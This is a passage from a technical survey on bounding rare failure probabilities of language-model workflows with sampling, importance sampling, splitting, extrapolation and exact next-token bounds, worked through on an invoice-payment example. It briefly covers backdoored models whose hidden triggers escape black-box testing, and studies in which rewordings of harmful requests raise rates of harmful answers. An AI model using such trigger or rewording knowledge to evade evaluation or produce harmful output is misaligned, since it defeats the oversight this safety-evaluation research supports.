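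The judge does not need a list of unsafe outputs either. Nazeri and colleagues consider it infeasible to write down every harmful response, so they define the harmful set by a procedure that classifies any given response. In the payment workflow, the judge compares the payment with the invoice, which also catches misreadings that nobody had thought of.

The unknown distribution does rule out several other things, though.

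### Exact calculation

Checking every possible output remains infeasible, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L texts of L tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an invoice extraction 30 tokens long could be any of about 9 × 10¹⁴⁰ texts. Using a smaller model would not reduce this number, because it depends only on the vocabulary size and the text length.

Without exact calculation, every bound has a chance δ of being wrong. The tester also can't predict the effect of changing one part. An engineer who has all the probabilities in PRISM can halve the checker's error rate in the model and calculate the new p immediately, but a tester who has only 1,000 runs of the old workflow has to run the new one to estimate the new p.

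Very rare failures also become hard to detect. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a verifier for language models, points out that most responses are individually unlikely but together form a tail containing violations that sampling rarely finds. *BEAVER* lists part of the output space to bound the rest. This method, which a later section covers, requires token probabilities.

### Coverage of the possible outputs

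A tester might also want to know how much of the output distribution a sample has covered. The missing mass is the total probability of all outputs that have not yet appeared, which is the probability that the next output will be new. The standard estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of outputs seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If 30 outputs appeared once each in 100 samples, the estimate is 0.30. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the idea to software testing, Alan Turing developed such estimators while breaking Enigma codes. I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

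The reason it works takes only a few lines. An output with probability q appears exactly once in n + 1 samples with probability (n + 1) · q · (1 − q)^n. Summing this over all outputs and dividing by n + 1 gives

Σ q · (1 − q)^n.

This is also the expected missing mass after n samples, because an output with probability q is still unseen with probability (1 − q)^n and then adds q to the missing mass. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives this identity and notes a small shift in it. The number of outputs seen exactly once in n samples, divided by n, has the same expected value as the missing mass after n − 1 samples, so it slightly overestimates the missing mass after n samples on average.

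For long free text, the missing mass is close to 1. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same prompts on gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, the number of distinct outputs averaged 98.7% of the number of runs for both models. On average, at least 97.4% of runs must then have produced an output seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass averages at least 0.974. At temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b.

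Short outputs behave differently. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), researchers asked models for a word associated with each of 490 cue words, 100 times per cue. At temperature 1, a Qwen model never gave more than four different answers to the same cue. At most three of those can have appeared just once, so the estimated missing mass for each cue is at most 0.03.

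If every output seen so far was safe, all the unsafe outputs are among the unseen ones, so p cannot exceed the missing mass. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this reasoning for fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. For long free text, the missing mass is close to 1, so this bound is nearly useless. This may be why the impossibility argument seems convincing to anyone who assumes that safety has to be established output by output, since the tests cover almost none of the distribution. The binomial bound does not depend on coverage, so it is still 0.003 after 1,000 clean runs, even if all 1,000 texts were different.

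The Good–Turing value is also an estimate, not a confidence bound. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes it as a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect that testers have not found. In one of the paper's simulations, each user meets one of 20 equally common defects. After 25 reports, the estimate averages 0.293, slightly above the true missing mass, which averages 0.277. But the estimate is at or above the true value in only 53% of samples, while a 95% upper confidence bound must be at or above it in at least 95%.

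Adding a margin for confidence makes the bound from coverage loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites McAllester and Ortiz's result that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most e^(−nε²). For 1,000 samples and a 5% chance of error, ε is 0.055, and this margin alone is about 18 times the bound from counting failures.

### How grouping changes the missing mass

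The missing mass depends on which outputs count as the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases separately increases the number of outputs seen once, and therefore the estimate of the missing mass. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and count the groups of equivalent answers.

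Grouping lowers the missing mass, but the groups must not mix safe and unsafe outputs. Suppose the company groups runs of version A by whether its log shows payment after the first, second or third attempt, or a handover. The first three groups have probabilities 0.933, 0.063 and 0.004, and 1,000 runs will very probably include all of them. The missing mass is then at most 0.0003, the probability of a handover. Yet p is 0.00214, seven times as high, because wrong payments look the same in the log as correct ones.

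Some questions do need coverage. Noorani and colleagues want to give the user a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. They can only sample the model, and the samples may not include the correct answer, so their sets can include an extra label, "everything else", for all unseen answers. A set with this label is certain to contain the correct answer but is of little use. On a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, with a target of 95%, their sets included the label for 16% of questions. Two earlier methods, extended to allow the same label and given the same average number of samples, included it for 70% and 61%.

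The method decides when to stop sampling by counting the outputs seen exactly twice, f₂. After n samples, one more sample reduces the missing mass by about 2f₂/n². When every output is different, f₂ and the estimated reduction are both zero.

Poor coverage is a safety problem because the tester cannot list every possible failure. A bound of 0.003 limits the overall rate of wrong payments but not their size, so an unseen error could be an overpayment of 50 euros or of 50,000.

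### Similar texts and different consequences

In many physical systems, one test covers more than the exact case tested. Suppose engineers know that a car's stopping distance increases by at most 2 metres for each extra kilometre per hour. If the car stops with 10 metres to spare at 50 km/h, it will also stop in time at every speed up to 55 km/h. The engineers can infer this because they can measure the distance between cases and know a limit on how fast the result changes with that distance.

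For text, neither is available in general. "Pay 1,000 euros to account 4417" and "Pay 1,000 euros to account 4471" differ only in the order of two digits, but at most one of them is correct. "Transfer EUR 1,000.00 to 4417" looks different from the first but has the same effect. Bensalem and colleagues note that a small change in wording may preserve the meaning or change it greatly. Some methods certify that a model tolerates a certain amount of noise in its tokens, but they do not determine whether two plans are equivalent. According to Bensalem and colleagues, nobody has yet constructed a suitable distance for the meanings that language models handle.

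Noorani and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that similarity measures for text exist, but that a set such as "all outputs within a radius of q" is usually impossible to list or describe in a useful form. Both objections seem right, and they apply to different tasks. Measuring the similarity of two given outputs can help group samples. Certifying a whole neighbourhood of unseen outputs would also require a reason to believe that safety does not change within it, and there is no such reason for account numbers.

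The binomial bound counts a clean run as one safe draw. It doesn't use any measure of distance between texts, and it doesn't show whether any particular text resembling that run's output is safe.

### Bounds from an assumed distribution

Analysts can replace the unknown distribution with one they can calculate with. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) does this for a loop in which a language model and a verifier work through four stages. It assumes that each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability, written s here because δ already has another meaning. The expected number of attempts is then 1/s per stage and 4/s in total. If s is 0.5, the loop takes eight attempts on average.

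The derivation is correct, but the result applies only to loops that satisfy the assumption. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a success probability of 0.9 at every attempt, and half are difficult, with a probability of 0.1. The average success probability is still 0.5, but easy tasks take about 4.4 attempts on average and difficult ones take 40, so the overall mean is about 22 attempts instead of eight.

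Assuming only a lower bound on s is safer. If s is at least 0.1 for every task, at every stage and after any earlier failures, the expected total is at most 40, even if s varies. The 0.1 still needs to be justified, and an average success rate from test runs is not enough to do so.

Running more tests does not correct a wrong formula. In the payment workflow, an engineer who applies version A's formula to version B gets less than half the true p, no matter how precisely they measured the three error rates.

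### The limit of black-box testing

The previous section claimed that no valid method can improve on the Clopper–Pearson bound for a clean record without further information. To prove this, suppose a method reports the bound b whenever n runs are clean, and b is smaller than 1 − δ^(1/n). Choose a number ε between the two, and consider a workflow whose failure probability is exactly ε. It completes n clean runs with probability

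(1 − ε)^n > δ.

In all these cases the method reports b, which is below the true value ε. Its chance of error is therefore greater than δ, so it does not reach the claimed confidence level. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, any method that always reports less than 0.00299 after a clean record fails in this way.

Reading the outputs carefully, instead of merely counting failures, does not avoid the problem. Take any perfectly safe workflow and build a second one that behaves identically, except that with probability ε it makes an unsafe payment instead. The clean runs of both workflows have the same distribution, so nothing in their text can distinguish them. (A method could report a lower bound in some campaigns by tossing a coin. But even for the perfectly safe workflow, it could report a bound below 0.002 in at most 37% of campaigns of 1,000 runs.)

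In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) applies this kind of argument to models with a hidden trigger. The safe and unsafe models give the same outputs unless the trigger is present, and a random test input contains it with probability ε. The probability that m test inputs all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.001, finding the trigger takes 1,000 inputs on average, and a 95% chance of finding it at least once requires 2,995. (Srivastava gives 2,996, from the approximation ln(1/η)/ε, where η is the accepted chance of missing the trigger.) Srivastava's main concern is a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use, which belongs with the later discussion of changing distributions.

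The proof allows for any workflow, including ones that no engineer would expect, but further assumptions can exclude some of them. For example, the checker rejects about 19 wrong extractions in 1,000 runs of version A. These near misses are evidence about p only if we know that a wrong payment can't occur in any way other than the checker passing a wrong extraction. To get below the zero-failure bound, the tester therefore has to justify an assumption about how the workflow fails, or obtain more than black-box access.

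### Conformal risk control

A related family of methods also works without a known distribution but changes the workflow to meet a target. Conformal risk control gives each output a reliability score and accepts the output only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the system abstains, for instance by passing the case to a person. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) examines when this can succeed for tasks such as extracting names from text or answering factual questions.

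The tester starts with calibration examples whose correct answers are known, and chooses a target α for the average error among accepted outputs. In Kotte's version, the tester begins with the strictest acceptance threshold and computes an upper confidence bound on that error. If the bound is at most α, the tester tries the next lower threshold, stops at the first one that fails, and uses the last one that passed. If the calibration examples are i.i.d. and later inputs come from the same process, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error among accepted outputs is at most α.

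No method of this kind can avoid abstaining if the model is too inaccurate. Let μ be the average error when the system accepts everything, and let a be the share of cases in which it abstains. Accepted outputs contribute at most α(1 − a) to the overall error. The others contribute at most a, because no single error exceeds 1. Hence

μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a, which gives a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For extracting names of people, places and organisations, Kotte found μ = 0.46, averaged over five models and three datasets. With α = 0.10, the floor on the abstention rate is 0.36/0.90, or 40%. In a batch of 1,000 documents, the total error is 460. If the system accepts 600 documents, their total error can be at most 60, so the other 400 documents must account for the remaining error of 400, which is possible only if every one is completely wrong. A real score will not separate the cases this perfectly, so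 the system will have to abstain more often.

The floor does not depend on the amount of calibration data or the quality of the score. For question answering, the floor was 57.8%. For filling in structured data records, μ was only 0.033 and there was no floor. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of at most 0.20. The most successful of three methods certified 80 of them. In the payment workflow, the extractor's μ is 0.02. If the company wanted at most one error per thousand accepted extractions, it would have to hold back at least 1.9% of all extractions, almost as many as there are errors.

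The guarantee holds on average over accepted inputs, so error rates can still differ widely between groups of inputs. In version B, the extractor misreads 2% of invoices, so the company can accept every extraction under a 5% target. But if all of a supplier's invoices have the difficult layout, the extractor would misread every one. The sets that Noorani and colleagues construct have the same limitation, since they contain the correct answer with the stated probability only on average over questions. The limitation also applies to p, which in version B is an average over ordinary and difficult invoices.

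A tester can get a bound for one supplier by sampling that supplier's invoices separately, or for one invoice by running the workflow on it repeatedly, as Nazeri and colleagues do for a single prompt. Each bound needs its own runs, so showing that p is at most 0.003 for each of 10,000 invoices, with 95% confidence for each, would take almost ten million runs even if none failed.

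## Bounding very small probabilities

With n test runs and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3/n, so a target ten times lower needs ten times as many runs. A company that pays a million invoices a year and accepts an average of one wrong payment a year needs p to be at most 10⁻⁶. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about three million test runs without a failure.

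| Target for p | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Time, one run after another | Cost at 10 cents per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 15 days | $300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 155 days | $3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 42 years | $300,000 |

The times assume 446 seconds per run, the average for the language-model simulations by Blando and colleagues. The price of ten cents per run is also an assumption, and at a dollar per run the costs in the last column would be ten times higher. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would reduce the 42 years to about 15 days, but the cost would stay the same. If a person spent one minute judging each run, the last row would also require about 50,000 hours of work.

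These counts apply only if no run fails. With one failure, the first row rises from 2,995 runs to about 4,740. To pass reliably, the workflow also needs a failure probability p well below the target. It completes the required runs without a failure only 22% of the time when p is half the target, and 74% of the time when p is a tenth of the target.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

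Aviation engineers work with far lower targets, such as a 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish such a figure. By the calculation above, the test would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

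Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix faults, but reaching very small probabilities this way still takes far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and multiply the versions' failure probabilities. Two versions that each fail with probability 10⁻³ fail together with probability 10⁻⁶ only if their failures are independent. Both may fail on the same difficult inputs, and confirming that the probability of joint failure is as low as 10⁻⁶ takes as many tests as the table gives for that target.

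Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If one starts with almost no information about a system and then sees it run without failure for some period, the chance that it will survive another period of the same length is only about one half. The calculation is short for separate runs and a uniform prior on p. After n clean runs, the probability that the next N are also clean is

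(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

After 1,000 clean runs, this gives a 50% chance that the next 1,000 runs will also be clean and a 0.1% chance that the next million will be. A test therefore supports predictions for about as many future runs as it included. Predicting further requires other evidence, such as a proof or experience with similar systems.

Many workflows have more modest targets. The first two rows of the table are feasible for a company with automated tests. The 1993 arguments do not count against them, because those arguments apply when one failure would be catastrophic or when the workflow will run far more times in use than anyone could test.

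### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability researchers, including Littlewood and Strigini, later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines such other evidence with test results. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution for p, which few engineers could defend in detail, but the conservative method needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴". Its result is the least favourable one that any prior consistent with that statement would give.

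Let θ be the engineers' prior confidence that p is at most ε, and suppose they want to claim that p is at most some larger value b. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, where a clean record is least probable among the values they trust. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where a clean record is most probable among the unacceptable values. After n clean runs, Bayes' rule then gives

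confidence that p ≤ b is at least θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that p is at most a tenth of the target | Runs for a target of 10⁻³ | Runs for a target of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830 | 0.83 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Engineers who start with 95% confidence need no test. If they start at 90% and want to claim a bound of 10⁻⁶, 1,000 clean runs raise their confidence only to 90.01%, so nearly all of the conclusion comes from the prior. For a bound of 10⁻³, the same runs raise it from 90% to 95.7%.

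The method is more useful when p may be exactly zero. Suppose engineers have a proof that no payment can leave before a check, and are 90% confident that the proof and the code it describes are correct. After 1,000 clean runs, the probability that the next 1,000 will also be clean is at least 97.4%, whatever the value of p if the proof or code is wrong. For the next million runs, the minimum is 90.1%, barely above the engineers' initial confidence, because a failure probability too small to show up in 1,000 runs could still produce a failure in a million.

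Conservative Bayesian inference makes it clear where the result depends on judgement, and it prevents an analyst from gaining extra confidence by choosing a convenient prior distribution. It cannot show whether 90% was a reasonable starting level of confidence. A regulator who accepts only 50% would ask for about four times as many runs.

### Importance sampling

The other way to save runs is to make failures more common during the test and then correct for the change. In version B of the payment workflow, only hard invoices, which make up 2% of the post, lead to wrong payments. If the tester can recognise hard invoices and knows their share, importance sampling takes three steps.

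1. Draw test invoices so that half of them are hard.
2. Give each run a weight, its true probability divided by its probability in the altered test. A run on a hard invoice has weight 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and a run on an ordinary one has weight 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.
3. Add up the weights of the runs that failed and divide by the total number of runs.

In the altered test, 13.55% of runs fail (0.5 × 0.271), and each failure has weight 0.04. The estimate therefore averages 0.1355 × 0.04 = 0.00542, the true value of p. An estimate from 1,000 altered runs is about as precise as one from 29,000 ordinary runs.

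In general, with the true probability q(r) and the score u(r) of a record r defined as before, let g(r) be the record's probability in the altered test. Then

p = Σ q(r) · u(r) = Σ g(r) · [q(r)/g(r)] · u(r).

The second sum is the average of weight times score over altered runs, so the estimate is correct on average. This requires g(r) to be positive for every unsafe run that can really occur.

The tester has to know enough to calculate q(r)/g(r). Any step that works the same way in both processes cancels out of the ratio. In the payment example, the models' probabilities cancel, so black-box access is enough if the tester knows the share of hard invoices. If that share is really 4%, the weight on a hard invoice and the estimate are both half what they should be, and adding more runs doesn't correct the error.

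A tester who alters the model itself needs the probabilities that both the original and the altered model give to every token written. For a conversation, the weight is the product, over all tokens in the model's turns, of the original model's probability divided by the altered model's (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). The probabilities of the user's replies cancel if the same simulated user talks to both models.

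### Low estimates with small errors

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far too low in nearly every campaign. Suppose a workflow has two causes of failure, with true probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, so p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The tester knows about the first cause and raises its probability to 0.5 in the altered test. The same change happens to lower the probability of the second to 10⁻⁵.

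In 99% of campaigns with 1,000 altered runs, the second cause never appears. The tester then sees about 500 failures, each with weight 2 × 10⁻⁵, and reports an estimate of about 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of only 0.03 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is eleven times this estimate. In the remaining 1% of campaigns, a failure with weight 10 appears and raises the estimate to about 0.01, roughly ninety times the true value. The average over all campaigns is correct, but the tester calculates the standard error from the observed weights alone, so it does not reflect the missing ones.

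*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment that estimated how often a small story-writing model produces toxic text. The researchers set up two sampling methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, for a strict definition of toxicity and then reused the samples for broader ones. For the strict definition, both estimates were within 8% of a reference value from about a million ordinary samples. For the broadest definition, the estimates were 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, while the reference was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The estimates were too low because both methods had concentrated their samples on the kind of text that the strict definition covered.

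Long texts can also produce very large weights. If the altered model makes each token of a 300-token answer slightly less probable, so that every ratio is 1.05, the weight of the answer is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million. Angell and colleagues therefore limit how far their altered model differs from the original and choose the settings expected to give the smallest error.

### Results on language models

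In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability that a small transformer outputs a particular token. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the highest-scoring token, so the randomness came only from the input, a string of independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and established the true values from 2³² (4.3 billion) samples. Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

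Two of the methods used importance sampling, drawing more of the inputs likely to produce the target token. A third split the model's internal activations (the numbers computed inside the network) into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part to turn n samples into n² artificial ones. Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than the third, and all three beat the best constant guess, which stood in for plain sampling.

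Importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Treating two parts of the activations as independent avoids the search, but that assumption can fail, just as the formula for version A fails for version B.

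Before scoring a method, Wu and Hilton also adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities of other tokens. A tester who already had those probabilities would have less need of the method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling estimates were often exactly zero, while the method that assumes independence tended to overestimate the probabilities. The true values for these tokens are also uncertain, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

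Angell and colleagues studied whole answers rather than single tokens. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them across 10,000 random samples. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. A single harmless answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when many people make the same request.

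They then sampled from altered versions of the models that gave harmful answers more often, and weighted the results to correct for the alteration. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers in the ordinary samples, so it does not cover the rarest cases. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², far too small for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was 0, but one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised it to 0.14.

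This method requires the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. In a workflow, the altered process would also have to produce the failures that arise from tools, retries and other components.

### Splitting

A rare failure often follows a sequence of less rare events. Splitting estimates the probability of each stage separately. If L₁, L₂, … are levels that every run must pass through in order before it fails, then

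p = Pr(L₁) · Pr(L₂ | L₁) · Pr(L₃ | L₂) · …,

where the last level is the failure itself. Four levels with conditional probabilities of 0.1 give p = 10⁻⁴. The tester runs the workflow until some runs reach the first level, saves their states, starts many new continuations from those states, and repeats this at each level.

In the ideal case, with 1,000 independent trials at each of the four levels, the estimate has a relative standard error of 19%. Splitting uses 4,000 partial runs to reach this precision, whereas plain sampling needs about 278,000 complete runs.

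In version B, a wrong extraction at the first attempt can serve as the first level, because every wrong payment starts with one. Out of 1,000 runs, about 20 reach it. The tester can save each of these states and continue it 50 times with fresh verdicts from the checker, and about 27% of the continuations will end in a wrong payment. The saved state has to include the invoice, because restarting with a new invoice after each rejection would remove the dependence that makes version B more dangerous than version A.

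This works only if the tester can save and restore everything that affects the rest of the run, including databases, files and the conversation so far. A sent email cannot be undone, so testing would need a simulated mailbox. Continuations from the same saved state also have to differ, but they might all be identical at temperature 0 on a server that reproduces its outputs.

Second, splitting requires a measure of how close a run is to failure. A rejected wrong payment, for example, is a recognisable near miss. But if a model swaps two digits of an account number in a single step with probability 10⁻⁶, there may be no intermediate event at which to split the run.

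Splitting draws every continuation from the original process, so unlike importance sampling on an altered model, it does not require token probabilities. Liu and colleagues apply a version of it to partly written answers. They start many answers, each with an equal share of the total weight, and pause them at fixed points to group those that seem similarly likely to become harmful. Promising groups receive more continuations. If a group with total weight 0.01 receives 100 continuations, each has weight 0.0001. The estimate of p is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

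The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it useless in practice. In the story task, with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ and a budget of 14,336 samples, random grouping returned zero in 91.2% of repetitions. Plain sampling would return zero about 84% of the time. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score reduced the rate of zero estimates to 2.9%.

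Even with this grouping, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. Plain sampling would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the gain was roughly equivalent to doubling the number of samples. Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on harmful requests, but they report reference probabilities between 0.0025 and 0.038 for Llama-3.1-8B. Plain sampling can measure these quite easily, so the results do not yet show that the method works for very rare failures of such models.

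Parulekar and Liu use splitting on the small transformers from Wu and Hilton's experiments. They define the levels by how far the target token's score is from the highest score. They sample internal activations instead of texts, using a probability distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs. The estimates were less biased than those of the method that assumes independence, but their errors varied more from token to token. The estimates can also include activations that no actual text would produce.

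The choice of score affected which method performed better. Wu and Hilton's score penalises a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and the method that tends to overestimate did better under it. Splitting did better on most comparisons that treated the two kinds of error about equally. An underestimate is usually the more serious mistake for a safety bound.

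### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Another approach estimates a separate failure probability for each of many inputs and extrapolates from the highest ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use it to predict, for example, the highest failure probability among 100,000 queries from a test of only 1,000.

They observe that the extremes often fall on a straight line in a plot of −ln(−ln P(n)) against ln n, where P(n) is the failure probability that one query in n exceeds. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.001. Then −ln P(n) falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, as n grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, one query in 10,000 will have a failure probability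 above 0.0056, and one in 100,000 above 0.021.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with four Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, failure meant producing one fixed harmful sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate without repeated sampling.

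The forecasts assume that the pattern in the sample continues beyond it. That is plausible when riskier queries are stronger versions of the tested ones, but a separate class of inputs may not fit the pattern. If one invoice in 10,000 were hard and the rest were completely safe, a sample of 1,000 would contain no hard invoices 90% of the time. All the measured failure probabilities would then be zero, with no trend to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues also point out that basing the forecast on ten values makes it sensitive to the particular sample, and they give no uncertainty bounds.

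Angell and colleagues combine their estimates for single requests with the same kind of forecast. They reworded each of 309 requests 25 times and used 30% of the results to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were close to the actual results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effects of new wording, which is easier than predicting the effects of new requests.

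### Upper bounds with proved coverage

Nazeri and colleagues object that the methods of Wu and Hilton, Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues give empirical estimates without guarantees of accuracy. Parulekar and Liu likewise describe their method as estimation, not certification. An estimate that is correct on average need not be an upper confidence bound. In the example with two causes of failure, such an estimate was too low in 99% of campaigns.

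Importance sampling can provide such a bound if the tester can prove a limit W on the weight of every unsafe run. Then q(r) ≤ W · g(r) for each unsafe record, and adding these up gives

p ≤ W · p′,

where p′ is the failure probability in the altered test. The altered runs are i.i.d., so the Clopper–Pearson method gives a valid upper bound on p′, and multiplying it by W gives a valid upper bound on p.

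For version B, W is 0.04. If 135 of 1,000 altered runs fail, the 95% bound on p′ is 0.154 and the bound on p is 0.0062, close to the true 0.00542. With 1,000 ordinary runs and five failures, the bound on p would be 0.0105. The improvement depends on knowing that ordinary invoices never cause wrong payments. If they might, W is 1.96 and the same altered runs give a bound on p of 0.30.

The tester always needs some knowledge of this kind. The true and the altered probabilities each add up to 1, so the altered test cannot make every run more probable. Some possible run must therefore have a weight of at least 1. Unless the tester can show that all such runs are safe, W is at least 1 and the bound cannot be lower than the zero-failure bound from ordinary sampling. This agrees with the black-box limit in the previous section.

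For text, the largest weight of an unsafe answer is generally unknown. A tester can limit it to 2 by drawing half of all complete answers from the original model, but if no unsafe answers are found, the resulting bound is up to twice as high as the one from plain sampling. Angell and colleagues can instead mix the two models token by token. If each model contributes half, the limit is 2 for each token, so over 100 tokens the limit on the weight is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

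Splitting has a similar difficulty. Suppose a tester bounds each of the four conditional probabilities with 98.75% confidence, so that all four hold together with at least 95% confidence. With 100 successes in 1,000 independent trials at each level, each bound is 0.123 and their product is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. But continuations from copies of the same saved state are not independent. To get 1,000 independent arrivals at the start of the last level, the tester would need about a million runs from the beginning, and those runs alone would give a tighter bound of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

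## Bounds from next-token probabilities

Every upper bound so far comes from a sample of runs, so it has some chance δ of being wrong. A tester with next-token access can read the probability that the model gives to every possible next token. This lets the tester bound the failure probability of a single model call without sampling. The tester lists the most probable outputs, classifies each one, and counts all other outputs as unresolved.

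### The output tree

The possible outputs for one prompt form a tree. The root is the empty text, and every branch adds one token. A text's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a text with probability 0.36.

For an unfinished text, the same product equals the total probability of all finished texts that begin with it. This requires every text to end eventually, which a length limit ensures. The tester therefore knows a branch's total probability before exploring it.

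Suppose the extractor in the payment workflow reads a badly scanned invoice, and there are three possible first tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The tester follows every continuation of the first token and finds correct extractions with a total probability of 0.65 and wrong ones with 0.05. A wrong extraction then has probability at least 0.05. It has probability at most 0.35, the value if every text in the other two branches were wrong. The second branch turns out to contain 0.19 correct and 0.01 wrong, which tightens the bounds to 0.06 and 0.16. In general, if U is the total probability of the outputs found to be unsafe and R is the unresolved probability, then

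U ≤ Pr(the output is unsafe) ≤ U + R.

These bounds have no confidence level because they involve no random draws. Each applies to one call, with one prompt and one set of sampling settings.

Under many rules, an unsafe beginning makes every continuation unsafe. If a rule forbids `rm`, which deletes files, nothing written after `rm` can make the shell command acceptable, so the tester can count the whole branch as unsafe. But if a rule requires a complete date, the tester has to wait for the finished text, because "2024" does not satisfy the rule but can still become "2024-10-15", which does.

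### The BEAVER algorithm

*BEAVER* turns this idea into an algorithm. The algorithm keeps a list, called the frontier, of the texts it has reached but not yet resolved. At each step it takes the most probable text on the frontier. If the text is finished, the judge classifies it. Otherwise, the algorithm runs the model once (a forward pass) and replaces the text with all its one-token continuations.

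A forward pass leaves the bounds unchanged, because the probabilities of the continuations add up to the probability of the text they replace. Each classification then narrows the bounds, which hold at every step, so the tester can stop at any time.

By default, the program stops when no text on the frontier has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. In the paper's toy example, a model is asked to list files and answers with a shell command, and the rule forbids `rm`, `chmod` (which changes permissions) and the password file. With ε = 0.08, the program stops after eight forward passes. It has found safe commands with a total probability of 0.58 and an unsafe one with 0.09, so the probability of an unsafe command is between 0.09 and 0.42. Counting `rm` and `chmod` as unsafe as soon as they appear would save three passes and raise the lower bound to 0.17.

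The tolerance limits each unresolved text separately. In the example, none of them has a probability above 0.08, but together they have 0.33.

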